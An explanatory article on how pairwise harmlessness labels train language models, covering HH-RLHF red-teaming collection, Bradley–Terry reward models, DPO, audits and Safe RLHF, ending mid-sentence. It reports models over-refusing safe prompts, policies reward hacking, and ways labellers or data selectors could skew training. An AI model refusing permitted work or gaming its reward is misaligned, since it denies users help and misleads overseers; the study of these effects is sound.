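# Relative harmfulness comparisons as training data for language-model safety: what the labels measure and how they can be gamed

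## How comparisons of harm become a training signal

A large language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in a vast body of text that includes insults, scams and instructions for crimes. Developers therefore train the model further before release, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines or redirects dangerous ones. Much of this later training relies on comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the less harmful one, and a training procedure uses many thousands of these labels to change the model's behaviour.

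Pairs are popular for practical reasons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good response. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta chose pairs for its models mainly because they allowed a wider variety of prompts.

### A labelled pair

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" One response suggests talking to the neighbour in a friendly way and, if that fails, complaining to the council. The other suggests hiding a sleeping tablet in a piece of cheese and dropping it over the fence. A labeller, who may be a person or another language model, marks the first response as less harmful.

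The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one *comparison*. The friendly word is the *chosen response* and the tablet is the *rejected response*. The simplest datasets record nothing else. The labeller gives no reason for the choice and no estimate of how bad the tablet would be.

### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected a large early set of such comparisons and published it as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company trained models on the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes more fully how people produced the harmful half of it.

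That half came from red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Crowdworkers, most of them hired through the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the interface showed two possible responses. The worker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation went on from there, usually for no more than four turns. Ganguli and colleagues had two reasons for showing a pair: it gave the attacker two chances per turn to catch bad behaviour, and it left behind a dataset of ranked responses. For training, Anthropic then turned the pick around, so that the response a worker had selected became the rejected one. (Asking for the worse response also limited what the data could teach about good ones.)

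Neither paper defines harm. Ganguli and colleagues call it complex and subjective and leave its definition to the red team. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would do about as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They vetted workers by reading samples of their writing, and did not filter anyone for disagreeing with other labellers. A message to a select group of workers suggested, among other ideas, that they could treat factual errors about important matters as harmful. "More harmful" in this dataset can therefore mean more helpful for robbing a bank, more insulting or, for some workers, more confidently wrong.

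Ganguli and colleagues counted only 324 red-team members, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks.

The interface let workers express how strongly they preferred one response. Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, with no ties. A worker who mildly disliked the sleeping tablet would have contributed the same training example as one who was appalled by it.

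The base dataset held about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. Workers made the helpfulness comparisons in a separate task, by asking for ordinary help and picking the better response. Anthropic then collected more data from improved models, but nearly all of it was about helpfulness. One later batch had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and another had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness comparisons. Almost all the harmlessness comparisons therefore show responses from an early assistant that had not yet been trained on human feedback. When Touvron and colleagues later used the public harmlessness set, they counted 43,966 comparisons, which fits the sum of the 42,000 and the 2,000.

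### From labels to scores

A label ranks two responses, whereas most training procedures need a number for one response at a time. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired choices. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of one response being preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

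$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the friendly word scores 2 points higher than the sleeping tablet, the formula predicts that labellers will prefer it 88% of the time, since $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. Equal scores give 50%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and a gap of 2 points equals about 350 Elo points by the conversion that Bai and colleagues use.

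Because the scores are hidden, developers train a second language model to estimate them. A model trained to rate harm is called a *safety reward model*. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which is higher for less harmful responses. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the chat model, replacing the final layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score.

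Training then adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. For each comparison, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, it reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one, and it grows as the order goes wrong. Its slope sets how hard each comparison pushes on the scores:

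| Score of chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of this label | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A comparison that the reward model ranks opposite to the label by 2 points pushes its scores about seven times as hard as one it ranks in agreement with the label by 2 points. This is sensible if the labels are correct, but nothing in the loss distinguishes a wrong score from a wrong label. If someone mistakenly marks the sleeping tablet as the less harmful response, and the reward model has already scored it low, the mistaken label will have a strong effect on the scores.

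Bai and colleagues used comparisons held back from training to check whether an 88% prediction comes true 88% of the time. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that their rankings were right a little more often than the formula predicted. Calibration was worse among high-scoring responses, which matters because training pushes the language model towards those responses.

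Using one number also makes the strong assumption that different kinds of harm can be compared on a single scale. One bad response to a prompt might be insulting and another dangerous, but the Bradley–Terry model places both on the same scale.

### From scores to a changed model

So far, training has changed only the reward model, which scores responses. Those scores can also improve the output of the assistant, which researchers call the *policy*, without further training. Ganguli and colleagues had a model write 16 responses to each message and kept the two that the reward model rated least harmful. Systems that used this method were the hardest to attack at every size tested, although they tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

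The more common approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which changes the policy itself. The loop runs like this:

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The reward model scores the response.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

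No person judges the responses inside this loop, and many of the prompts are new too. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their collected data and 369,000 written by a language model. The reward model has to generalise from the labellers' judgements to score responses to all of these prompts.

It can do this reliably only for text that resembles what it saw in training, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, the policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

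$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty for a single response is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so it is large for text that the policy has become much more likely to write than before. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and discourages it from giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

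It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it might be unnecessary. Touvron and colleagues used a coefficient five to ten times larger and found the penalty useful for stabilizing training and reducing *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high scores from the reward model but low ones from people. The two teams used different models and data, so their experiences don't settle the question.

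Bai and colleagues point out that a model can probably get a very good harmlessness score on a red-team prompt just by replying "I can't answer that." Developers therefore combine the harmlessness reward with a reward for helpfulness. Anthropic trained one reward model on both kinds of comparison. Meta trained two, and used the safety score whenever a prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

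The method changed models' behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers try to elicit harmful responses from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This was harder with larger RLHF models, while plain language models showed no such trend.

### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is cumbersome because it uses several models at once and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

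The derivation starts from the RLHF objective above. For any given reward, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-scoring responses. The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Turning the equation around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

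$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now the Bradley–Terry model helps, because it uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term is the same for each and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy, its frozen copy and the labelled pair:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

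The loss is the same as before, except that the policy's own change in probability replaces the score. Training makes the friendly word more likely and the sleeping tablet less likely, relative to the starting model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. This weighting seems to be needed, because when Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without it, the language model could degenerate.

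With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score gap of 2 requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The probability of a whole response is a product over all its words and word fragments, so a change this large can come from much smaller changes to each: about 22% if spread evenly over a hundred of them.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as RLHF with PPO in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train. In RLHF, the policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them. In standard DPO, the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so a type of harm that never appears in the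 pairs gets no direct correction. A wrong label also affects the policy directly, because DPO has no separate reward model to average it against similar cases.

### Other sources of labels

HH-RLHF is one of several sources that recur in research on harm comparisons. These sources differ in who judges and what else the labeller records.

- BeaverTails, from Peking University, has 361,903 pairs that crowdworkers ranked once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, took the prompts largely from Anthropic's red-team data and also had workers check each response against 14 categories of harm.
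- PKU-SafeRLHF is a successor with 166,800 comparisons, 19 categories and three grades of severity. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, had people and AI label the data jointly.
- Meta's Llama 2 data comprises more than 1.4 million comparisons for safety and helpfulness together, made under written guidelines. Touvron and colleagues added Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons when they trained their safety reward model.
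- AI labellers can replace the crowd altogether. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a language model make 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, each under one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and left the rest of the RLHF process as it was.

Datasets of this kind stay in use long after the models that generated their responses are obsolete. BeaverTails contains responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) still used BeaverTails for safety training and measured harm with the project's cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

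### Who can exploit the labels

At each stage someone or something has room to push the result away from what the labels were meant to achieve.

The policy can game the reward model during training without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well, and Bai and colleagues warn that it may exploit any weakness in the reward model without human judges finding its behavior any better. To test for this, they split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while checking them with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data can share the same weaknesses.

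A labeller can reverse the training signal by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, carelessly or on purpose. The signal is only the order of the two responses, so swapping them trains the model toward the opposite preference just as efficiently. Bai and colleagues describe a 2019 accident in which a bug flipped the sign of the reward while researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The resulting model was optimised for negative sentiment but still wrote natural language.

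Whoever selects the data can change what a model learns without changing any labels, by choosing which prompts to include, which model writes the responses and which comparisons to discard. Honest developers make such choices all the time. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences, and Meta left out every comparison in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response. Someone with worse motives could make the same kinds of choices to skew what a model learns, using only comparisons whose labels any fair labeller would endorse.

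## Less harmful does not mean harmless

Even when a label is correct, both responses may be acceptable, neither may be, or only one may be. The sleeping-tablet response becomes the chosen response when it is paired with one that recommends rat poison.

### Why the scores have no zero

The Bradley–Terry model carries this gap over into the scores. Take any scoring function $r(x,y)$ and add an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

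$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

The predicted chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The added amount cancels, so $r'$ and $r$ make the same prediction for every pair and have the same loss on any set of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons therefore can't distinguish them. Conversely, since $\sigma$ gives a different output for every input, two scoring functions that make the same predictions for all pairs of responses to a prompt must have the same score gaps between those responses, so their scores for that prompt can differ only by a constant. Rafailov and colleagues call such scoring functions equivalent.

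A real pair shows what this means for harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH-RLHF, reproduce a conversation in which a user posing as a detective wants to frame someone for murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. The chosen response asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick instead. The rejected response proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. Compare this with two harmless answers to the question about the barking dog, a friendly word and a stern note, where the labeller slightly prefers the friendly word. With invented scores, the two pairs could look like this:

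| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Predicted chance of this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barking dog | 5 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| Framing a suspect | −4 | −6 | 2 | 88% |
| Framing a suspect, with 10 added to both scores | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88% |

The second and third rows fit the labels equally well, even though in the third row advice on framing a homeless person scores higher than advice to have a friendly word with the neighbour.

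*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, notes that comparisons fix Bradley–Terry scores only up to an additive constant. This matters little in chess, because chains of games link the players and one constant covers them all. Responses to different prompts are never compared with each other, so each prompt has its own unknown constant.

A trained reward model still outputs a number for each response. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted the scores to average zero for each prompt, so a score of zero means "typical for this prompt". A typical response to the detective's question could be terrible. Bai and colleagues warn that their scores "are not directly meaningful", and they looked only at differences between scores when they tested for gender bias.

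In practice the constants may not be arbitrary. Bai and colleagues also scored replies from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a separate dataset in which people had marked each AI reply as harmful or not. The harmful replies scored significantly lower, even though they came from different conversations. A likely reason is that one network scores every prompt, so if it learns to mark down slurs in one conversation, it will probably do so in others. This consistency is a useful by-product of how the network generalises, but the training loss doesn't reward it, so a developer who relies on it has to check it against judgements of single responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, similarly says that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device" and that its users should judge it by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces.

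### Where the missing zero makes no difference

The constant does not matter for the main use of these scores. The policy determines the response but not the prompt, so a bonus added to every response to a prompt does not favor one response over another.

The closed-form solution for RLHF with a drift penalty makes this exact. The previous section gave the formula without showing why it is the best policy, and the argument is short. For one prompt, the policy $\pi$ maximises

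$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The formula's policy is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The policy has no influence on the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Now add $f(x)$ to every score:

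$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{f(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, e^{f(x)/\beta}} = \pi^*(y \mid x)$$

The factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in every term above and below the line and cancels. All the rows for the detective's prompt therefore lead to the same trained model. (The constant can still make training noisier, which is why earlier work normalised the scores.)

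DPO uses $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of equivalent scoring functions contains exactly one of this form, so DPO does settle on a constant. That constant isn't useful for judging harm, because a DPO score of zero means that the trained model is exactly as likely to write the response as the starting model was.

### Where it does matter

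The trouble starts when someone uses the scores, or the chosen responses, for a purpose other than ranking responses to one prompt.

The simplest case is a threshold, as when a chatbot blocks every response that scores below zero. Adding 10 to the scores for the detective's prompt lets both responses through. Filtering a dataset by score has the same problem. A subtler case is Meta's switch between two scores for Llama 2, which also relied on a threshold. Two responses to the same prompt could end up on different scales, so the constant would no longer cancel when they were compared.

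Picking the best of several samples always produces a winner, even if every candidate is bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) measured how often the winner fell short of a minimum standard. The number of such failures more than doubled as the number of candidates per prompt rose from 1 to 32, presumably because a larger pool gives an imperfect scorer more chances to overrate something. Letting labellers reject every candidate records whether any of them is acceptable, and a system that used this signal to withhold answers cut the failures by 70%. The mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, but the experiments used the sentiment of film reviews, so the numbers may not carry over to harm.

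Scores are also hard to compare across prompts, because each prompt's scores can include a different constant. If one model scores 3 on medical prompts and 1 on legal prompts, the difference may reflect only these constants. The difference between two models' average scores is still meaningful when both answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel.

Imitation is perhaps the easiest case to overlook. Developers often train a model to copy the chosen responses before training it on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this for DPO when the model that wrote the responses isn't available, so that the starting model's outputs resemble the data. But imitation ignores the rejected response, and the comparison with that response was the only evidence that the chosen one was any good. For example, a model that copies the chosen response to the detective learns to help frame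 homeless people.

### An audit of the chosen responses

How much this matters depends on how often the chosen response is bad. Chehbouni and colleagues checked this by hand for the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. They read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then labelled a random sample of about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen responses. They judged whether each chosen response was acceptable on its own, and didn't dispute the crowdworkers' ideas of harm.

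| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 43.7% | Asked about paying a worker off the books, the assistant suggests places to buy a slave |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Asked for a list of perverse words, the assistant prints a placeholder |
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Told that old people are a burden, the assistant calls this unfair and offers to talk about it |

A response counted as acceptable if the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Unhelpful responses were harmless only because the assistant wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it. If the sample is representative, roughly 18,000 of the 42,000 chosen responses are harmful.

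This is less surprising given how Anthropic collected the data. Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so later turns often began after the conversation had already gone wrong. Workers picked only the more harmful response, and the other was labeled "chosen" without anyone endorsing it.

Datasets other than Anthropic's have the same problem. Chehbouni and colleagues report that annotators of BeaverTails judged 45% of the preferred responses harmful. Harmful responses were less common in a small set of hand-made harmlessness tests in BIG-bench, a collection of language-model benchmarks. Of its 58 preferred responses, 62% were acceptable and 12% were harmful.

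With 4,200 items, the sampling error on these percentages is only about 1.5 percentage points, but the judgements behind them are less certain. The authors labelled the conversations themselves, once each, and then had 400 labelled a second time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.50 for those 400. With categories of these sizes, that means the two labels matched for about 70% of the items. In one disagreement, an assistant had said it would rather see the Black Lives Matter movement be less confrontational, which one annotator called harmful and another found acceptable.

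The disagreements mostly balanced out, with 162 responses labeled harmful in one pass and 170 in the other, so the overall split seems more reliable than any single label. A classifier gave a similar split on the whole harmlessness set, but this is weak confirmation because it was trained on the same labels and correctly identified only 52% of the acceptable responses.

The figure for acceptable responses is low partly because the audit counts confused responses as unacceptable. It also found that 56% of the chosen responses did no harm. A developer who only wants to avoid the worst outcomes would be satisfied with an assistant that doesn't understand a request for bomb instructions.

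### What models learned from this data

To see what effect the data has, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models that were already old in 2024: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose these models because none had received extensive safety training, so any caution the models showed afterwards would have come from HH-RLHF. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses for one pass through the data, then trained it with DPO for two passes.

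Each model was trained on three versions of the data: the helpfulness comparisons alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without comparisons whose prompt included one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Excluding those comparisons removed about 4% of the full dataset.

They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A safe prompt might ask how to terminate a contract. Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

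| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
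| | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Models trained without the harmlessness comparisons refused almost no prompts, while models trained with them refused roughly half of the unsafe prompts and between a sixth and a third of the safe ones.

However, some of these answers may not be real refusals. The study detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models had picked up the confused style of the chosen responses. Asked about terminating a contract, Pythia apologised and said it didn't understand the question. GPT-2 gave a similar answer when asked how Skynet wiped out humanity in the Terminator films. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full data, against 0.1% after helpfulness training alone. String matching can't distinguish a model that declines a dangerous request from one that has learned to sound confused, and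 it misses refusals worded differently. The refusal rates are therefore best read as how often the models used a few familiar phrases for not answering.

Refusal rates also varied by the group mentioned in the prompt. A second test used 2,500 prompts about discrimination, with 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts for each of the 50 identity terms. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with the word "hispanic", but 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young".

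The paper connects this to where the words occur in the data. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half, where workers were trying to provoke the assistant, while "old" and "young" are more common in ordinary requests for help. Removing comparisons that contained identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every term, which supports the explanation. Removing them also lowered GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts by 12 points, and the paper doesn't recommend the filtered data as an improvement.

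Training on the full data still made the models less toxic, even though almost half of the chosen responses in the comparisons were harmful. In a test described in an appendix, the models were given toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web, and wrote 25 continuations of each. With helpfulness training alone, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 54% of these openings. With the full data, it did so for 16%. The other two models improved less, from 65% to 44% and from 60% to 49%.

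### Can a ranking of two bad responses help?

Chehbouni and colleagues use the term "illusion of choice" for the 43.7% of conversations in which the labeller had no harmless response to pick. Anyone who reads "less harmful" as "harmless" will wrongly think the labeller picked a good response in these conversations. One could reply that training doesn't need a good response, because if the ranking is correct, moving the model away from the worse response and towards the better one still reduces harm.

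Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this reply in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, though they studied general ability rather than harm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways on pairs of responses written by weaker models. Imitating the chosen responses cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The model improved by learning from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, even though copying the chosen ones made it worse.

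The effect was larger when they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model partway through its training. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original data, for which much stronger models wrote and judged the responses, gave a score of 63.0.

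Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. They represent each model as a direction in space and measure its quality by the cosine of its angle with the true direction. This cosine is $\alpha_c$ for the model that supplies the chosen answers and $\alpha_r$ for the one that supplies the rejected answers. On average, a training step moves the student along the chosen model's direction minus the rejected model's. The component of that step along the true direction is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. If the cosines are −0.2 and −0.5, both models are worse than guessing, but the difference is +0.3, so the student still moves the right way. The rest of the step is error. The proof assumes that this error doesn't reinforce the student's own mistakes too strongly, which is usually true when there are many dimensions, and that training stops before the error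 builds up.

This is a good answer to the charge that both responses were bad. It doesn't settle the matter for harm, for three reasons.

First, a comparison between two responses indicates which way to change a model but not how far. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model had used about 6 headings per response before training, and afterwards it used 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Nothing in the pairs indicated how many headings were enough. The over-refusal in the audit may be a similar case, since a preference for the more cautious response doesn't indicate how much caution is enough.

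Second, the difference has to be about harm. Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests on their Tülu models. Training on the best of the weak pairs lowered the average score from 93.2 to 85.5, and training on the original data lowered it to 87.3. They suspect that the prompts rarely brought out useful differences in safety. They also note that the 3-billion-parameter model was easier to trick into harmful answers than the smaller one, so on this measure the pairs favored the less safe model. They leave open how to choose pairs that make a model safer. The detective's conversation raises the same doubt, because it's hard to say which of the two responses is worse. Chehbouni and colleagues note that the chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF often convey the same meaning, and ranking two equally bad responses doesn't show a model how to be less harmful.

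The third problem is specific to DPO and similar methods. The DPO loss depends only on how likely one response is relative to the other, so the gap between them can widen while both become less likely. The lost probability then has to go to some other response that nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show this in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained small models to prefer the answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. With OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01.

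"Unintentional Unalignment" reports an attempt to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests using direct preference optimization (DPO). In more than 70% of the training pairs, both responses were refusals, so most of the labels ranked two acceptable responses. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4% of unsafe requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. A separate reward model would at least have scored a response outside the labeled pair, although that score might have been wrong.

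The damage came mainly from pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations in the model. Removing those pairs largely prevented the damage, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. On HH-RLHF, that remedy would also train the model to imitate harmful responses, since more than four in ten of the chosen responses are harmful according to the audit.

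## Adding absolute labels, margins and severity grades

A comparison records only which of two responses is less harmful, but labellers know more than that. Someone who marks the sleeping tablet as less harmful than rat poison can usually tell that neither is acceptable, and has some idea how much worse the poison is. Several projects have asked labellers for this extra information and used it in training.

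### A border between safe and unsafe

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) followed the BeaverTails procedure to collect absolute safety labels and separate rankings for harmlessness and helpfulness. Crowdworkers marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14 harm categories. The helpfulness rankings were used to train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used together to train a cost model.

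Write $C(x,y)$ for the cost of a response, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the worker marked the response unsafe and $-1$ if the worker marked it safe. For a comparison with rejected response $y_r$ and chosen response $y_c$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_r) - C(x,y_c)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_r\, C(x,y_r)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_c\, C(x,y_c)\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the order reversed because the more harmful response should get the higher score. The other two terms use the absolute labels, and each is small when an unsafe response has a cost well above zero or a safe response has a cost well below zero.

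Suppose a worker ranks rat poison as more harmful than the sleeping tablet and marks both unsafe. Here is the loss for two possible sets of costs:

| Term | Poison 2, tablet 1 | Poison −1, tablet −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Label for the poison | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| Label for the tablet | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| Total | 0.75 | 3.75 |

The gap is 1 in both columns, so the ranking term is the same. The label terms make the loss five times as large in the second column.

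Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms are really comparisons too. Imagine that every prompt has a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

$$P(y \text{ more harmful than } y_0) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

Marking the tablet response unsafe amounts to ranking it as more harmful than $y_0$, a hypothetical response on the border between safe and unsafe. Nobody has to write $y_0$ or know what it would look like. Its score is zero for every prompt, which gives the scale a fixed point that comparisons alone lack. This assumes that labellers draw the border in the same place for a question about a dog as for a question about a bomb.

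Under this formula, a cost of 2 predicts an 88% chance that a worker would mark the response unsafe, and a cost of 4 predicts 98%. A higher cost can therefore reflect greater certainty that a response is unsafe, as well as greater harm. An insult that everyone would call unsafe might score as high as instructions for poisoning a reservoir.

Some evidence suggests that a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Ji and colleagues trained a cost model in the same way on PKU-SafeRLHF and asked people to grade responses on a four-point scale where only the top grade counted as safe. A cost of zero fell between the third and fourth grades.

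Meta ran a cleaner test of what the labels add when it trained Llama 2. Its labellers also recorded whether each response was safe, and Meta trained the safety reward model with and without an extra loss term for these labels. The extra term raised the share of unsafe responses that the model detected at a fixed cut-off from 73.0% to 90.4%, but ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. One would expect this if the model can already learn to rank responses from comparisons, and the labels mostly help it separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

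Meta's labels also show how often a comparison straddles that border:

| Responses in the pair | Share of safety data | Ranking accuracy with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

In 82% of the comparisons, both responses were safe or both were unsafe, and on these the reward model did only slightly better than chance. More than a third of the chosen responses were unsafe, close to the 44% that the audit found in HH-RLHF. But Meta knew which of its chosen responses were unsafe, so it could have excluded them from any training that copies the chosen responses.

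### Training under a limit on harm

A meaningful zero lets a developer set a limit. Dai and colleagues wanted the policy to be as helpful as possible while every response had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every response the policy might write, so they limited the average instead:

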